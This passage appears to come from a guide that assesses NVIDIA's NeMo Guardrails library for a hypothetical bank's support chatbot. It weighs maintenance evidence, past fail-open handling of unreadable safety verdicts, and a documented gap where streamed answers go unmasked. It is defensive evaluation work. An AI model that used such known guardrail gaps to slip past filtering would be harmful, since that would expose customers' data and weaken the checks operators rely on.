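Suppose the bank from the first example is considering NeMo Guardrails 0.24.1 for its support chatbot. The bank wants to mask email addresses and card numbers in answers and to block prompt injection. The table shows what it can learn from NVIDIA's documentation and release notes, Liao's tests and the package index.

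| Signal | Public evidence | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Active maintenance | Six releases from October 2025 to May 2026, and more since | How long NVIDIA will pay for the work |
| Number of maintainers | Five first-time contributors in the March 2026 release, at least two apparently from companies with a product to connect | How many NVIDIA engineers could take over if the main ones left |
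| Time to fix | Release notes list many repairs | The delay for security flaws that people reported privately |
| Enforcement path | Built-in checks must return an explicit decision since version 0.24.0 | Whether the bank's own custom flows obey that decision |
| Behaviour on failure | Version 0.24.0 stopped treating unreadable safety replies as passes | What each outside detection service does when it fails |
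| Release integrity | PyPI shows whether a file came through Trusted Publishing | Whether an intruder controls the pipeline |
| Detection | Published scores for some of the available detectors | Recall and false alarms on the bank's customers |

NVIDIA has maintained the project well. It releases a new version about every six weeks, far more often than LLM Guard did in its last year, and it has repaired the design that let the regex fault through. But because of these repairs, the code that handles verdicts is new, and users have had little time to find its flaws.

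The library does not mask streamed answers, a documented gap that affects the bank directly. The bank can turn streaming off, or block the answers it would otherwise mask. It should also rewrite any older custom check that returns only true or false.

On this evidence, the bank could reasonably adopt the library for answers that are sent complete rather than streamed. Before launch, it would need a canary test for each route, a few hundred labelled messages from its own customers to measure detection, and a trial with the detector switched off. It should pin version 0.24.1 and let a bot propose updates. Six months without a release would be a good reason to start looking for a replacement, since the project would have missed about four releases at its recent pace.

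The bank still wouldn't know how many people at NVIDIA work on the library or what the company plans for it. The bank can ask, and if protecting customers' data depends on the answer, it should get a commitment in a support contract.
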